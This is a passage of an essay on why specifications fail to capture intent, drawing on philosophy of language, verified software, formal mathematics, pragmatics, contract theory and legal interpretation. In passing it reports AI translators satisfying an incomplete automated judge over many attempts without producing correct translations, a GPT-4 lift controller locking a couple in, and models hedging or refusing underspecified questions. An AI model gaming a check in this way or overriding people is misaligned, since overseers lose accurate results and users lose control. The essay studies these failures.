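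The diner could add these conditions to the order, but the new sentences would need a background of their own. Searle also held that much of the background consists of skills and habits, which aren't sentences. Some philosophers of language would reply that a steak in concrete satisfies the literal order but isn't what the diner meant. This makes little difference to someone writing an objective, because the requirement is missing from the words either way. Searle's argument shows that the text alone is not enough, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could acquire the background as waiters do.

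### What could fix the meaning?

Kripke found one answer in Wittgenstein. We say that someone means addition by "plus" if their answers agree with the community's often enough, and if even their mistakes look like failed attempts at our procedure. Such judgments are useful when, for example, we buy five apples from a grocer. This answer also suggests testing a machine by asking it about many cases and checking whether its answers match ours.

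However, the community's record is also finite, and quus-like functions fit it as well as they fit one person's. Parikh adds that communal usage is correct only relative to some prior purpose. These objections matter little for ordinary requests, since people have already talked about nearly every way a waiter might bring coffee. They matter more for an optimiser that reaches outcomes nobody has described.

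Others look to causes to explain meaning. *Meaning and reference* (Putnam, 1973) argues that two speakers in identical psychological states can still mean different things by the same word, which suggests that the world around them helps to fix its meaning. Parikh gives a simple example. In "Penglish", the word "potato" means tomato and "tomato" means potato. A program that answers questions about stories in English works equally well in Penglish. If John gives Jane five potatoes and she returns three, she has two left, whatever "potatoes" means. But someone who asks for "potatoes" in a shop and refuses tomatoes shows that they are speaking English.

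Putnam objected that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. If we write down that a word refers to whatever causes its use in the right way, the word "causes" can be given a rearranged reading like any other. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) answers that a correct reading has to conform to the causal constraint itself, not just make a statement of that constraint true. This reply seems right, and it implies that an author can't create the constraint by writing it down.

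For a machine, the practical equivalent is to connect it to samples, such as a real cup of coffee in front of its camera. This rules out Penglish and most rearrangements, but it doesn't determine which feature of the sample matters. The coffee is also a hot drink, a brown liquid and a source of caffeine. The most prominent cause isn't always the right one either. Putnam notes that textbooks may well be the main cause of our beliefs about electrons.

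Lewis preferred a different constraint, on the things that words might refer to. Some classes of things follow real similarities in nature, while most are arbitrary collections, and the more natural classes are better candidates for reference. Lewis ranks silver things above metal things, followed by green things and then grue things. All of these rank far above the countless classes whose members have nothing in common. Even the single object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe can be a referent, though a less eligible one than some others. On his view, the correct reading of a language best balances choosing natural referents against making what its speakers say true.

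This gives a reason to prefer "green" to "grue" that doesn't depend on which words came first. Lewis wanted to treat quus the same way, because its definition joins two unrelated rules with an "otherwise". The philosopher Paul Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Lewis also conceded that rabbit parts are hardly less natural than rabbits, if at all, and thought a sensible realist should accept some indeterminacy. Accepting it is reasonable in conversation, but an optimiser may score highest in the small region where two almost equally natural readings disagree.

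### Do different learners find the same concepts?

Even if Lewis is right about the world, this helps a machine only if it learns to divide the world as we do. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth has worked on since 2021, predicts that very different learners in the same environment will mostly arrive at the same high-level concepts, because those concepts summarise the information useful for predicting things far away. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which one agent can translate another's concepts, but researchers have to study actual networks to find out how often those conditions hold.

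*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) compared networks that process pictures with networks that process text. Using captioned pictures, it checked which other items each network treated as most similar to a given picture or caption. More capable language models agreed more closely with the vision models, but the best score was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

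Jha and colleagues (2025) provided stronger evidence in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a passage of text. The researchers learned to translate one network's embeddings into another's without seeing any passage embedded by both networks. The translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction.

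This task is harder than Quine's in one respect, because there is no shared object, like his rabbit, to link the two networks. It still works because the distances between passages form a pattern that few rearrangements preserve. The café example works the same way. If "has" must mean having, only the ordinary reading makes "Ann has coffee" true and fits everything else. But both networks learned from human writing, so their agreement may reflect our concepts rather than natural ones.

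Models of matter are a better test of that. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka et al., 2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins, and found that the good ones represented familiar substances in similar ways. For structures very different from the training data, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information. An agent that maximised something unusual could well end up with such structures.

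Other results count against convergence, at least in its simplest form. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) studied a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, which researchers hope to read as concepts. The tool was run repeatedly on the same network, changing only the random starting point. With about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across runs. Since the network never changed, this may be a fault in the tool, but researchers can't yet use it to list a network's concepts reliably.

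Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some common similarity measures give larger networks higher scores merely because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still agreed significantly about which items were close neighbours. That kind of agreement may be enough to distinguish coffee from tomato juice, but it doesn't determine exactly what counts as coffee.

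## Do programs and theorems escape the difficulty?

A word like "coffee" leaves room for interpretation, but a computer runs a line of code the same way every time, whatever its author had in mind. Proof languages are just as exact, and a program can check every step of a proof written in one. As with the rules of Go, people rarely need to argue about what the symbols mean. But a program or formal statement can still differ from what its author wanted.

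### Specifying a sorting program

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. The obvious specification is that the output is in order:

output[i] ≤ output[j] whenever i < j.

A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. An optimiser searching for the shortest program that meets the condition might well produce this one.

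The author can add that the output must have the same elements as the input. If this only means that every number in one list also appears in the other, a program may still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The condition must be that each number appears equally often in both lists. Every list of numbers then has exactly one correct output, since the smallest number must come first, the smallest of the rest second, and so on.

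People usually sort records, though, and two records can have the same value in the field being sorted. Someone who has arranged their emails by sender and then sorts them by date probably expects emails from the same day to stay in order of sender, but the two conditions allow any order within a day. They also don't define how to order words. A program that compares the standard numeric codes for letters puts "Zebra" before "apple", because capital letters have lower codes.

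The conditions don't limit running time either. A program could try every possible arrangement until it found one in order. Twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so at a billion a second this could take about 77 years. A limit of 100 comparisons for twenty items would exclude that program and still allow the usual good methods. Some of those methods need memory for a second copy of the list, so a specification for a small device may have to limit memory too. None of these conditions prevents the program from also doing something unrelated to sorting, such as emailing the list to a stranger.

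Each of these requirements is easy to write once someone has thought of it, and after a page or so there may be nothing important left to add. The rescue from the burning building was harder to specify because the Outcome Pump could use anything in the world, while a sorting program that can only rearrange a list has few ways to produce unexpected results.

### What broke in verified software

Some programs come with a computer-checked proof that they meet their specification. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for faults in three such systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three were research prototypes that kept copies of data on several servers. IronFleet's and Verdi's developers set out to prove that the group of servers behaves like a single server. Chapar's developers set out to prove a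 weaker property, that nobody sees an effect without its cause, such as a reply without the message it answers.

The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require servers to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, the tools could approve an incorrect program |
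| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that a single read would return a client's whole request, and crashed when it didn't |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

If a client asks a server to add one to a counter and the network delivers the request twice, the server could add two and still satisfy IronFleet's specification. This is the same kind of gap as the empty list.

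Most of the 11 bugs in the linking code closely resemble specification errors, because the proofs depended on false assumptions about the network and disk. Chapar's algorithms were proved correct for a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. In one test, a client stored "NA" and then replaced it with "Request", and a second client answered "Reply". A duplicate of the first update then arrived and restored "NA", so a third client saw the reply but not the request.

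On a strict count, the specification was at fault in only 2 of the 16 cases, but the count rises to 13 if the specification includes what the proofs assumed about their surroundings. Three prototypes are too few to generalise from these proportions. The absence of protocol bugs is more impressive, since Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched for such bugs, which are common even in mature unverified systems. Verification seems to have worked very well on the part it covered.

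### Misstated theorems

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. When Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes the statement as written, even if the statement contains a mistake. Some mistakes are easy to make. For natural numbers, Lean gives 2 − 3 the value 0, so the familiar rule (a − b) + b = a is false. If an author accidentally includes two contradictory assumptions, any conclusion can be proved from them.

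*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) audited 488 competition problems that researchers use to test AI systems on proofs. Each problem has an English version and a Lean version, and the two differed for more than half of the problems. The audit led to corrections in over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as written because of errors such as a missing bracket or the wrong function from Lean's library.

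The error rate is more than half, but many of the errors are minor. Often the English problem requires finding a number, while the Lean version supplies the number and requires only a proof that it is right. This makes the problem easier but leaves the theorem true. Other changes are more serious, such as proving a claim only for nonnegative numbers when the problem concerns all real numbers.

AI systems now translate English problems into Lean. Ospanov and colleagues compared two ways of checking these translations. In one, an automated judge translated the Lean back into English and used a language model to check whether the result matched the original problem. In the other, people who knew Lean read the translations. The figures here cover the test half of the original problems.

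| Translator | Attempts per problem | Accepted by the automated judge | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The judge was stricter than the people when each translator had one attempt. With 128 attempts, the judge accepted nearly everything, but the people accepted only slightly more than before. The most likely explanation is that the judge's standard for a good translation was itself an incomplete specification, and the extra attempts gave each translator many more chances to satisfy it, whether or not the translation was right.

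### Erdős problem 124

Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 in Lean without human help.

The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Can we make every sufficiently large whole number by adding powers of these numbers, using each power at most once?

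In the version Aristotle proved, 1 counts as a power of each number. For 3, 4 and 7, the available pieces are therefore

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

For any numbers d that qualify, the powers of each d that come before a piece of size x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these totals over all the d's gives at least x − 1, so each piece is at most one more than the sum of all the pieces before it. If the earlier pieces can make every number up to S, a new piece no larger than S + 1 extends the range without leaving a gap, so we can make every whole number.

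In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three co-authors asked a harder question, which excludes the smallest powers, the 1s, and requires that the chosen numbers have no common factor. For 3, 4 and 7, the list then begins 3, 4, 7, 9. It can't make 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8, so the short argument can't start.

Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether the result was a big deal. Bloom replied that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem that Erdős had asked in two problem collections published in 1997, but that its proof did not appear to address the harder version. Bloom speculated that Erdős had the harder version in mind and miswrote it. But the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If so, Erdős may have meant to ask the easier version.

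The Lean statement therefore matched a published text, but that text may not have matched what Erdős had in mind. No proof checker can settle that, and Erdős can't be asked because he died in 1996.

### The Navier–Stokes prize

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f and div u = 0,

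where f is an outside force such as gravity. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether smooth flows can break down. Its official problem statement is Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), first written in 2000, and it accepts a proof of any one of four claims. Under (A) and (B), every smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. Under (C) and (D), some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. (Each pair covers fluid filling all of space and fluid in a repeating pattern.)

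(A) and (C) could both be true, because a fluid might never break down on its own but still break down under a particular force. Someone trying to prove (C) can choose that force, but a counterexample to (A) must work without any force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September with a Lean proof, uses this freedom in its solution. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the solution establishes the two claims that amount to a disproof. The fluid starts at rest, and its speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, explain where the force comes from. The proof constructs a flow that blows up, puts it into the left side of the equation and defines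 f as whatever is left over. If f could be anything, almost any flow would do and (C) would be trivial. Fefferman's condition requires f to be smooth, and the hard part is keeping it smooth right up to the blow-up.

Many experts had still been thinking of a fluid with no outside force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the prize problem was settled but the most important problem was not. Diego Córdoba, who had worked on blow-ups with a force, thought including a force made complete sense because all known fluids are subject to some force.

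Constantin and colleagues proved that the force in OpenAI's construction can't simply be removed near the point of blow-up. Their theorem covers any construction that, like OpenAI's, has a core exactly symmetric about an axis and certain limits on how fast the average flow around that axis grows. However, Lei and Ren (2026) showed in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* that a uniformly small force is enough for blow-up if the fluid is already moving at the start.

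In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to prove that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that their proof builds an approximate solution numerically and then shows that an exact one lies close to it. The proof, which also has a Lean version, answered the question most experts had cared about. Under the official wording, it counts the same as OpenAI's result, because a force of zero is a smooth force.

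So the wording did differ from what many experts intended, but Fefferman offered the four options, including (C), on purpose, to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem." (C) was therefore not a slip like the missing hypothesis in a Lean file. The experts disagreed about what the heart of the problem was, and Howlett's description of OpenAI's route as a loophole is fair only from the point of view of those who had the unforced case in mind.

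The statement did omit a condition elsewhere. Its errata add that, in the repeating case, the pressure must repeat too. Without that condition, a pressure that falls steadily in one direction could set a resting fluid moving at any speed with no outside force, so the same starting conditions would have many solutions.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allows for some mistakes of this kind. A counterexample may earn a small award instead of the full prize if the original problem survives rewording. But this rule doesn't apply to Navier–Stokes or P versus NP, for which the institute evaluates an answer in either direction in the ordinary way. The institute also has sole discretion over whether a solution satisfactorily answers the official questions, so even here someone has to interpret the text. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

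### Catching the mistakes

An author can test a specification before anyone relies on it. For example, trying the list 3, 1, 3 reveals the flaw in the sorting rule that loses duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues recommend both testing specifications and proving that they have the properties their authors expect. AI provers can help too, since a surprisingly easy proof is a reason to reread the statement. Joseph Myers, another participant in the discussion of problem 124, suggested running AI systems on a whole library of formal conjectures and reporting every misstatement they find.

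Software can also make sure that a prover doesn't change the question. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems on Erdős problems, accepts a proof only if it passes Comparator, a program that checks it against a trusted Lean statement. Somebody still has to decide which statement to trust. For 17 problems that had no existing Lean version, an AI pipeline wrote one and Bloom checked that it was faithful to the original. Bloom was well placed to do this because Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously and, according to Quanta Magazine, Bloom had already worked out the most sensible version of each. Checking faithfulness takes knowledge of the surrounding mathematics and a sense of which questions Erdős would have found worth asking, as well as an ability to read Lean.

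*M2F* (2026) describes a system that translates textbooks and papers into Lean. Here too, a human expert makes the final check of each statement, because AI reviewers may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote it. For the textbooks, the experts checked every theorem the system had to prove and found none that needed changing, so careful translation is possible.

Experts also make mistakes when judging whether a Lean statement matches its English original. *Fyan* (2026) tested two automated ways of making this judgment on 300 pairs that experts had already labelled. One method asked a model for a direct verdict, and the other compared the statements part by part, at about twenty times the cost. Under the original labels, there were 45 pairs that only the direct method got right and 22 that only the part-by-part method got right. With verified labels, the figures were 24 and 43, so errors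 in the experts' labels had made the worse method look better.

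## How do people communicate with incomplete instructions?

Unlike someone writing a Lean statement, who tries to leave nothing to the reader, people giving everyday instructions make little effort to be complete. Someone who asks a flatmate to "get some milk" doesn't say how much, from which animal or by when, yet the flatmate usually brings the right milk.

### Grice and common ground

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how this works in lectures in 1967. His cooperative principle holds that people in a conversation normally contribute what its purpose requires, and expect each other to do so. They give enough information but not too much, say only what they have reason to believe, keep to the point and try to be clear. Suppose a driver who has run out of petrol is told "there's a garage round the corner". The speaker hasn't said that the garage is open, but the remark would be pointless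 if the speaker thought it was closed, so the driver infers that it is probably open.

Grice also used the term "common ground" in those lectures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. Clark (1996), in *Common Ground*, describes it as in effect the sum of two people's mutual knowledge, beliefs and suppositions. An example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why these must be mutual. Ken and Maggy each believe that they are meeting at noon, but if Ken doesn't know that Maggy believes it, he may not bother to go. They need a shared basis, such as a phone call in which they agreed on the time, that lets each of them know what the other believes.

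An author can safely leave something out only if the reader knows it and the author can count on the reader knowing it. A reader who knows everything the author left out may still go wrong by not realising which parts the author was relying on.

### From "some" to "not all"

Linguists and psychologists have expressed Grice's reasoning mathematically in the rational speech act model, which Degen (2023) reviews in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*. In this model, a listener works out what a speaker probably meant by considering what else the speaker could have said.

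Suppose a speaker says "Alex ate some of the cookies". This is literally true even if Alex ate all of them. Assume that Alex ate either all of the cookies or only some, and that the listener initially thinks these equally likely. The speaker knows which is true and can say only "some" or "all". A literal listener who hears "some" learns nothing, and so still assigns a probability of 1/2 to Alex having eaten only some.

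The model's speaker chooses a word u to convey a meaning m with a probability proportional to

exp(α × [ln L(m | u) − cost(u)]),

where L(m | u) is the probability that the literal listener gives to m after hearing u. The number α, often called the speaker's rationality, sets how reliably the speaker picks the better word. If words cost nothing and α is 1, the whole expression reduces to L(m | u). When Alex has eaten everything, "all" therefore has a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of 1/2, so the speaker says "all" with probability 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3. When Alex has left some cookies, "all" would be false and the speaker always says "some".

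A listener who knows this about the speaker can apply Bayes' rule:

P(some but not all | "some") = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4.

The probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4 only because the listener considers the speaker's choice of words, and the result depends on the assumptions. With α = 2, it would be 5/6. If the listener had started out 90% sure that Alex would eat everything, and the speaker chose words as before, the probability would be only 1/4. Degen reports preliminary evidence that prior beliefs affect this particular inference less than the model predicts.

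The speaker's knowledge also matters. Someone who has seen only half the plate might say "some" without meaning to rule out "all". Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) built this into the model, and its predictions fitted people's judgements well in two experiments. The question the speaker is answering matters too. In Schwarz's *RSA models of scalar implicature*, "we have apple juice" suggests that there is no orange juice if the question was "what kind of juice do you have?", but not if it was "do you have apple juice?". Schwarz is suspicious of the usual practice of setting α to whatever value matches people's answers, because it seems to presuppose an independent way to measure how much speakers care about being understood.

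The speaker's formula also suggests why people don't mention squid in cake recipes. Suppose a cook who reads "bake a cake" is already 99.99% certain to leave out squid. Adding "without squid" would raise the logarithm of that probability by only 0.0001, so even a tiny penalty for extra words would outweigh the gain. For a reader who thought squid as likely as not, the gain would be 0.69. For the same reason, the user of the Outcome Pump didn't mention explosions, but the pump had none of the expectations that make such omissions safe.

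Anyone who applies the model has to list the possible meanings and the things the speaker could have said. This is easy in the cookie example, but when the request is to rescue someone from a fire, most of the difficulty is in listing the possible outcomes.

### Why contracts have gaps

Grice describes speakers and listeners who both want the message to be understood. A buyer and a seller may each prefer a reading that favours them, so they write contracts, but these have gaps too. A complete contingent contract would state what each party must do and receive in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment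 for rotten peas.

A contract with a farmer may not mention hurricanes because the parties didn't think of them, or because they decided a clause wasn't worth the lawyer's time. If a hurricane has a 1% chance of happening and would put $200 at stake, a clause that costs $50 to draft saves an expected $2. Other terms are useless because no court could check them, such as a promise that the farmer will try hard.

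Other gaps are deliberate. The parties may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or prefer to let a judge decide later with better information. One party may also keep quiet about a risk only they know about, as a farmer might if asking for a flood clause would reveal that the field floods.

When an unforeseen case arises, a court can read an implied term into the contract, such as an obligation to deliver peas that people can eat. Most disputes never reach court, because a seller who delivers rotten peas loses customers and may feel ashamed. The parties can also agree on new terms, although the old contract affects the price. A seller with a right to deliver peas the buyer no longer wants can demand money for giving up that right.

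Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to AI with an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot earns reward for moving boxes across a room. One day a vase is in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A worker who is paid per box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases either, will walk around it because the worker knows other people would object to the breakage and expects to suffer for it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They want AI systems to predict which actions a community would condemn and to count that condemnation against those actions.

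"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. A robot carrying boxes should normally avoid breaking a vase in its path, but breaking it may be fine if the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need. It may be wrong again if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will harm their recovery.

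Economists have also found that making one part of an incomplete contract more exact can make the result worse. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can work better. By the same reasoning, the designers of a self-driving car might need to weaken a precise reward for speed if they can only roughly reward consideration for other drivers.

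The comparison between robots and workers under contract holds better for their knowledge of what is expected than for their motivation to do it. A fine or a bad reference doesn't influence a robot unless someone includes it in the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognise this and propose an internal substitute for guilt and shame. The designer would then have to decide whose disapproval counts, and whether it still counts when nobody finds out that the robot broke a vase.

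*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to score every possible answer to every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of just 100 words.

### No vehicles in the park

A judge who fills a gap has to decide how much weight to give to a rule's words and how much to its purpose. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. He thought that the rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but that people could argue about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, where the word "vehicle" has the open texture that Waismann described. Lon Fuller replied with a case in which local patriots want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal as a memorial. He thought the truck was obviously allowed, and that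 we can see this only by asking what the rule is for.

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested which account fits how people judge whether a rule has been broken. They first asked 272 volunteers about a restaurant owner who bans dogs to stop them from bothering customers. About 90% thought that a quiet dog in a handbag broke the rule, although it bothered nobody, while only 27% thought that a noisy robot dog did. They were almost evenly split on a guide dog, which 48% considered a violation.

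In their next study, 200 volunteers judged cases under four rules, including one against vehicles in a park and one against shoes in a house. The researchers independently varied whether someone broke the rule's text and whether they defeated its purpose. The table's examples come from the shoes rule, which is meant to keep the floor clean, but the percentages are estimates for all four rules together.

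| Example | Breaks the text | Defeats the purpose | Judged a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty boots | Yes | Yes | 93% |
| Brand-new shoes | Yes | No | 62% |
| Bare, muddy feet | No | Yes | 22% |
| Bare, clean feet | No | No | 4% |

The text mattered more than the purpose, which favours Hart, and the result was similar among participants with legal training. The vehicles rule was the one exception. The harmless vehicle in that example was a toy car, which most people apparently didn't consider a vehicle.

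The preference for text depended on what else the researchers asked. In a later study with 364 people, some participants judged only whether someone had broken the rule or its text, while others also judged whether that person was morally to blame. Without the question about blame, cases like the new shoes and cases like the muddy feet scored almost the same on a seven-point scale, at 3.46 and 3.54. With the question, cases like the new shoes scored 4.58 and cases like the muddy feet scored 3.45. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people feel freer to say that the rule was broken when they can say separately that nobody is to blame. The results don't settle whether purpose is part of what people mean by a rule, or whether they mean only the text and sometimes let their moral views interfere.

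These participants knew exactly what each rule was for, and still disagreed about many of the cases where its text conflicted with its purpose. But they were judging whether someone had broken a rule, not deciding what to do. A waiter can believe that a guide dog breaks a no-dogs rule and let it in anyway. Someone who gives instructions cares more about what the waiter does than about how the waiter interprets the rule.

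### What language models fill in

People now give incomplete instructions to language models as well. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well the models fill the gaps. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, describing products and explaining code. At least one of three human annotators had judged each requirement important. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements, and the researchers checked the model's answers against all 20.

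On average, models did 22.6% worse on a requirement when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements, such as opening with a summary, reaching that level in 70.7% of cases. For requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather, they reached it in 22.9% of cases. Avoiding the vase is also a conditional requirement, since it matters only when there is a vase.

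The models' guesses were also unstable. Success on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as success on stated ones. When a company updated its model, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably guess right more often, but that wouldn't remove the instability, because no one has agreed to preserve the defaults that developers rely on.

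Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem, because performance on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as prompts grew longer. Yang and colleagues got better results from software that searches for the requirements worth stating and leaves out those the model already meets. People do something similar when they write a recipe without saying not to add squid, but they have to guess what the reader will assume, while the software can test what the model does without being told.

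A person who receives an unclear request can also ask what it means. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites earlier work in which models given underspecified questions sometimes asked for clarification, but also hedged or refused to answer. Asking helps only if the model notices that the question is missing information.

### Borrowing from the courts

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift and told it to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. During a lockdown for a deadly virus, a couple who seemed unaware of it asked to go to the lobby. The model locked them in the lift to keep them safe, but later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm than good. It applied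 the same law both times but interpreted "harm" differently.

The researchers measured such disagreement by asking five models whether answers from real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the written principles for Anthropic's Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations.

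Courts narrow such disagreements with canons of interpretation, which are customary guidelines for reading statutes. He and colleagues turned these into twelve instructions, such as to read a rule narrowly or broadly. They tested the instructions on the five most disputed rules, giving all five models the same one each time. The models generally disagreed most, or nearly the most, when they received no instruction, but for the rule about humanity's benefit, only a few of the twelve reduced disagreement.

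They also tried rewriting rules, as a legislature might. One model judged each conversation under all twelve instructions, and another searched for wording that made the twelve verdicts agree more. For the rule "minimize overall threats to humanity", average disagreement fell from 0.413 bits to 0.033. An eleven-to-one split gives 0.414 bits, so the original wording produced about as much disagreement as one dissenting verdict in every conversation.

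Some of this agreement came from changing what the rule required. The original rule on torture required the model to "discourage and oppose" it, while the revised rule required the model not to "promote or condone" it. An answer about how to bake bread does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict reader could decide that it breaks the original rule but not the revised one. The revision is probably what the rule's author wanted for the bread question, but it also permits a neutral answer to a user who asks whether torture is acceptable, which the original ruled out. Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements may still not match the rulemaker's intent. For example, a rule that every answer must contain the letter "e" would produce almost perfect agreement.

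### Is language necessary?

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, both between people and between people and machines. LaCroix grants that such communication isn't sufficient, and offers the weaker fallback claim that language is highly valuable for aligning values.

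LaCroix argues that misalignment is mainly a problem of missing information. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder. In a standard economic model, if the homeowner knew everything the builder knows, they could write a contract that made the builder act exactly as they wished, even if the builder cared only about money. Conflicting aims are therefore not enough to cause a problem. Problems can also arise when aims agree perfectly. If one player picks a number and both win a prize when the other guesses it, they will usually lose. LaCroix concludes that complex cases of alignment require language, because it can convey information in as much detail as anyone wants.

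The result about the homeowner assumes that someone can enforce the contract. A homeowner who sees the builder leave with the money but can't do anything about it doesn't lack information. LaCroix also classifies cases as informational when both parties know the same facts but no court can verify them, although the parties couldn't solve the problem by telling each other more.

Even when the problem is missing information, LaCroix has shown only that language can supply it, not that nothing else can. The player who picked the number could hold up fingers. A hundred nods or shakes of the head are enough to pick out one objective from 10³⁰, if someone can present the options. Language is much better at presenting them, especially when they involve things nobody can point to, such as what to do about the peas if there is a hurricane. A programming language can express that condition too. If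 programming languages count as linguistic communication, the claim that language is necessary becomes easier to accept, but it no longer implies that designers must build machines that can hold a conversation.

LaCroix also argues that hard-coded objectives are too rigid, as hand-written rules were in early AI. A machine could instead infer people's objectives from their behaviour, but LaCroix replies that many different objectives fit the same behaviour, that people often act against their own interests, and that asking someone what they want is much faster than watching them. The point about speed is a good one, especially when a mistake would be serious. But LaCroix compares the ambiguity of behaviour to Kripke's puzzle about rules, and that puzzle applies to words as well. Someone who says "plus" could mean a different function that gives the same answers for every sum they have done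 so far, just as someone who adds could be following that function. People resolve both ambiguities with assumptions they already share, so language can't be the source of all those assumptions.

LaCroix writes that if a future language model understood language and was better aligned as a result, this would be further evidence that robust alignment requires language. It would show that language helps, but to test whether language is necessary, we have to look for alignment without it. A guide dog knows a few commands and no grammar, yet it steers its owner around obstacles the owner never mentioned, and a well-trained one will refuse an order to walk into traffic. LaCroix could answer that this isn't robust, because the owner can't explain a new kind of danger to the dog. That may be right, but "robust" then needs a definition that doesn't already include the ability to follow an explanation.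 Without one, the argument supports only the claim that language helps.

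## Can a specification point to human judgement instead of spelling it out?

An indirect specification defines a machine's objective by reference to a process, such as human reflection, instead of listing what the process would conclude. Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. Similarly, someone who makes a will rarely lists everything their children may need over the next twenty years, and instead appoints a trustee to decide how to spend the money.

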